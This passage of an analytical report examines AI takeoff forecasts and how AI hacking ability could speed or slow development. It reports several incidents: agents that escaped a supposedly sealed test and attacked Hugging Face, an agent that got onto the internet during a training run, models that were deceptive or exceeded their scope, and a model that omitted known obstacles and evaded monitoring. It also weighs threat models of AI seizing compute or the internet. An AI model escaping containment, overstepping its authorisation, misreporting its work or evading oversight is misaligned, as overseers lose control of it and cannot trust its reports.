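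Finally, models need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly replaced human text with practice on tasks whose results can be verified. This method would also suit much of AI research, but it is harder to use in fields such as biology.

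### How strong the loop is now

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The result is very sensitive to r. With b = 1 and software that starts out tripling every year, the equation gives 1.5 years for an r of 1.55 (the middle of the range), 11 months for 1.9, and more than four years for 1.2.

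These estimates come from research that people did, and they apply only once AI has taken over all of it. To judge the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

r × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of software improvement)

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. Capability is measured by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by roughly 6.5 points when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). With r = 1, the product therefore exceeds 1 if each point on the index adds more than about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

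Cunningham and colleagues know least about the middle number. They estimate it by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make staff nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

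The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their own gains, and note that labour is only one part of research. If the true figure is closer to METR's 1.9, the gain per point is at most about 4%, and the loop would have to be almost four times as strong to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, the technology writer who compared Anthropic's scores with the rest of the industry's, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

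However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, each of those points added about 15%, which is just enough to meet the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, falling to about 13% per point at Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate and about 8% at their highest. That 8% is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, so if the staff's fourfold figure and the highest estimate of r are both right, the acceleration is already self-sustaining.

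Two of the paper's authors call the calculation in their METR note "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's team for this, so the two papers are not independent findings. Better estimates would require figures that only the companies have, such as how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

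Direct tests of AI on research problems give some reason to expect diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think AI is taking only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions.

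That result fits the apple-picking model, because people had already taken the easy improvements. But it may be out of date, since METR published the study in July, four months before GPT-6.2 Astra's score on OpenAI's own NanoGPT test jumped. If models keep improving that fast, they may soon find improvements that the six models METR tested could not.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of these economic loops adds to that of the research loop, and the total has to exceed 1. On the 9% figure, the research loop contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply more than about 0.4. They would work more slowly, since companies have to build data centres and power supplies. Local opposition can also stop construction, and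 it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Acceleration in some skills and not others

Even a loop that sustains itself might not produce superintelligence. The loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, but AI could do that without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, and they expect it in easily checked work such as software, games and mathematics.

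*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. A system gets good at solving problems by working on them, and it can't find every kind of problem inside a data centre. Learning to run a company or treat patients might require slow, expensive experience in the real world, even for a system that can quickly rewrite its own training code.

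The best reply is that faster AI research might reduce the need for experience. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Nobody has shown that a narrow system would make such a discovery, but AI researchers are already looking for discoveries of this kind.

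Hacking results are often easy to check, so in a narrow acceleration AI could improve at hacking much faster than at other skills. Chan and colleagues name hacking and mathematics as fields in which AI "could become superhuman" long before it does so in general. They regard that as relatively good news, because it would give society more time to respond. They ask governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but they do not treat superhuman hacking as a sign that general superintelligence must be close.

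### What forecasters base their dates on

The AI Futures Project built its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, around the date when AI could take over coding and then direct its own progress. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group moved its dates back at the end of December 2025 and now expects superintelligence in 2034. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the original scenario. The revision came more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the 2026 hacking results did not influence it.

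Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey that asked more directly about acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at prediction) gave 8%.

In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help. He was forecasting automation, while the survey asked about acceleration. If r is below 1, AI could build its own successors and each generation could still take longer than the last. Clark and the superforecasters therefore disagree less than they appear to, though if Clark is right, the sudden increase in researchers would probably speed up progress at least temporarily.

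Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations of recent trends in time horizons for AI research suggest AI will complete months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Hacking scores could support these extrapolations only indirectly, as further evidence that models can work for a long time without help.

Some of the latest forecasts are much shorter. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Defense One, 19 November) that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. The growth model tests this argument. For superintelligence to arrive as early as 2027, the loop would have to strengthen very quickly, or a burst of automated research would have to carry AI most of the way there.

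Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also thinks superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He calls AI's abilities "spiky" and gives mathematics as a field where it is already superhuman in many ways. He lists cybersecurity among the most important skills to watch, along with persuasion and strategic thinking, but his reason is what it would allow an AI to do if the AI didn't reliably follow human intentions. Similarly, Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how people could lose control of AI, not as evidence that AI progress could accelerate.

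## How hacking ability could itself speed or slow AI development

Hacking ability could change the pace of AI development even if it didn't help predict that pace. A program that could only break into computers could not help anyone design a better model, so its success would not be a sign that AI research was about to speed up. But a company could use it to steal a rival's research and make faster progress. If the program broke into a hospital during a test, its developer might stop work for a month. Neither effect would require any of the five links from hacking to takeoff to hold.

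Claims that hacking ability speeds or slows AI development need their own evidence. There is good evidence that it slowed development slightly in 2026. The ways it could speed development up are still mostly hypothetical.

### Stolen models and methods

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model without paying to train it. A thief could also take a company's research methods, which would help with the next model too. A third route is distillation, training one model on another's answers, which requires only enough access to ask the other model questions.

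In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical hacking rating for Astra. Its new precautions included encryption and better protection for model weights. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, also mentions stronger protection against unauthorised distillation.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including technology companies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's claims because it sometimes invented results. Newer models are much better at hacking, and a similar campaign against an AI company could plausibly target its model weights or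 research notes.

A stolen model is no better than the original, so copying weights helps the thief catch up but doesn't advance the frontier. Stolen methods could speed up progress at the frontier itself. Suppose two equally good companies each discover ten useful improvements a year, four of them the same. If they stole everything from each other, each would have 16 improvements instead of ten, and both might progress up to 60% faster. The real gain would be smaller, because rivals already share much of what they know.

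Theft could also make companies less willing to slow down. A company that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on safety tests without losing its lead, but not if a rival has just copied its best model. Nobody knows how much this would change the pace of development. Protecting against theft probably slows development, because researchers work more slowly with restricted access to networks and tools.

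### Computing power taken without permission

AI systems might also speed up their own development by taking over enough computers to run more experiments or more copies of themselves.

Dario Amodei has warned that a "swarm" of AI agents could soon take control of the internet. Many of the experts interviewed for CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* think this is unlikely. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out that the internet is made up of many separate networks. They connect through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". The internet's designers also built it to survive the loss of any part.

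Misra's argument works well against the idea of total control. But variety may protect the internet less than it used to, because Anthropic says a single model, Mythos Preview, found serious flaws in every major operating system. An AI seeking computing power would also need only a few places with the right chips, not the whole internet.

John Thickstun of Cornell University argues that an AI takeover would require enormous computing power, which depends on advanced chips that are scarce and subject to export restrictions. He thinks AI agents would need human help to get many more chips. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, says the same shortage limits criminals who use AI.

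Agents could get around the shortage of chips by hacking into a data centre that already has them. But the owners would probably notice when expensive machines stopped doing their customers' work. Taking over chips also doesn't add to the world's supply, so it would speed up AI research only if the chips had been used for something else, or if the agents used them better than their owner did. Many of the most suitable chips belong to AI companies, which already use them for AI.

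Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is more worried than Misra or Thickstun. He compares AI agents to an invasive species that displaces what was there before, and says that "in principle, yes, AI could take over the internet". Moshe Vardi of Rice University worries more about an industrial disaster, and notes that an attack could cause one without affecting the whole internet. Gary Marcus doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but thinks they might cut off a region by shutting down a power station. Such damage would be more likely to slow AI development than to speed it up, since data centres need electricity and governments would probably respond with new restrictions.

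### The Hugging Face break-in

The closest event so far to Amodei's swarm is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test on models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and that it did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

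METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The break-in showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack nobody asked for, which people who fear losing control of AI can cite as evidence. But it is not an example of AI using hacking to speed up its own development, because the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to gain computing power or build a better version of themselves. Elon Musk nevertheless counted it as evidence for his claim that the singularity has begun.

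Jon Crowcroft, who blamed poor sandboxing, and Marcus both read the incident as a failure of precautions. Woodward and Rogoyski argue this more fully, saying that people chose to disable the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. In their account, the models then followed instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models "going rogue" because they shift the blame away from the people who made those decisions.

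OpenAI has some evidence for this reading. *Path to Astra* reports that, according to tests OpenAI ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the models having run with fewer safeguards than usual.

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but in September an agent in a training run still got onto the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. The agent exploited a configuration mistake, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Crowcroft could fairly call this incompetence too, but it is harder to dismiss because OpenAI was already on alert. Precautions have to improve as models get better at finding mistakes in them, and that takes time and money that could otherwise go into making models more capable.

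### Pauses and withheld releases

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future Astra versions longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

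The September incident led to a second pause at OpenAI, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September and reports that training resumed on 1 October. Other press reports date the incident to 20 September, in which case the pause lasted less than two weeks.

OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models, but without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It plans to train them this way until it has adequate safeguards. Before the second incident, it had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging. It had also used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every connected service. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later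 found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

This work could slow development for longer than the pauses did. If security permanently took a tenth of a company's research computing power, and research effort depended equally on researchers and computing power, effort would fall by about 5%. That loss is small compared with the speedup from AI, which METR estimated was making research inside Anthropic 1.9 times as fast. Training without the internet may also slow development if it gives models less practice at tasks that require the live web.

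The pauses themselves probably slowed progress very little. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a month with no progress would leave it about 1.2 points behind. OpenAI never stopped completely, and its competitors did not all pause at the same time. Despite the delays, GPT-6 Astra's general score was close to the industry's trend in September.

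### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

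Jain's reasons did not include hacking skill, so the decision is weaker evidence that hacking ability slows development than the pauses are. There is probably an indirect connection, because a model that ignores the limits of its task is much more dangerous if it can also break into well-protected computers. OpenAI's safety plan for Astra covers this combination by requiring safeguards against unauthorised actions by a highly skilled model, even when no user has bad intentions.

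The delay was short. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra two to seven weeks after that planned date, on 17 November. OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The extra weeks don't seem to have fully solved the problem. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows human intentions. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI may have judged that the new model was good enough overall, or that stronger safeguards made up for its faults.

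Commercial pressure also limits how long a company will wait. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes heated competition between the two companies for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

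### Restricted releases

Withholding a model from the public slows AI development less than pausing its training, because the developer can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but could keep using and improving it. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking functions, which restricted customers more than OpenAI's own researchers.

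The US government imposed a much broader restriction in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. The models' ability to find critical flaws in software reportedly prompted the restriction. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

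A restriction like this could slow development by reducing revenue, since customers help pay for the chips that train the next model. But it would have to last a long time to matter much, because investors also help pay for the chips. It could also push other countries to build their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries could build models as good as the leading ones, and they recommend that the others use open-weight models as a fallback.

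### How far behind open-weight models are

No company or government can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because anyone may already have a copy. Users can also remove its safeguards. A restricted release can therefore keep a hacking skill out of general circulation at most until open-weight models match the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026. The four-month figure comes from narrow hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model gets stuck on one because it lacks hacking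 skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same point.

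Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skill during 2027, Help Net Security reports. He bases this on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April. Haigh's forecast would still come true even if the lag were 15 months.

The lag could well grow, because AISI measured it before any open-weight model had matched the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, was a first test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had averaged five months earlier, which is consistent with AISI's estimate. But on ExploitBench it did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the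 best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Mythos Preview's leap was largest in exploit development, and Kimi K3 had not yet reproduced it.

A lag of a few months is an urgent problem for defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer think powerful hacking tools can be kept only in friendly hands. Withholding a model still gives organisations some time to repair their software, but they have to act quickly.

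The lag between open-weight and closed models matters much less for takeoff than for security. An open-weight model that matches last winter's closed models lets many more people carry out cyberattacks, but it doesn't advance the frontier. Frontier companies already have better models for their own research, and usually far more chips to run them on. AISI also warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities, so they don't show that open-weight models are equally close behind at AI research.

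Open-weight models could still affect the pace of AI by limiting how long the leading companies are willing to pause. If all the closed developers stopped for seven months and the open-weight developers kept going at the same rate, the open-weight models would catch up in hacking by the end. The leaders would lose their advantage, and the public would have models as dangerous as the ones the leaders had held back. But some open-weight developers may rely on distillation from closed models, in which case a pause would slow them too.
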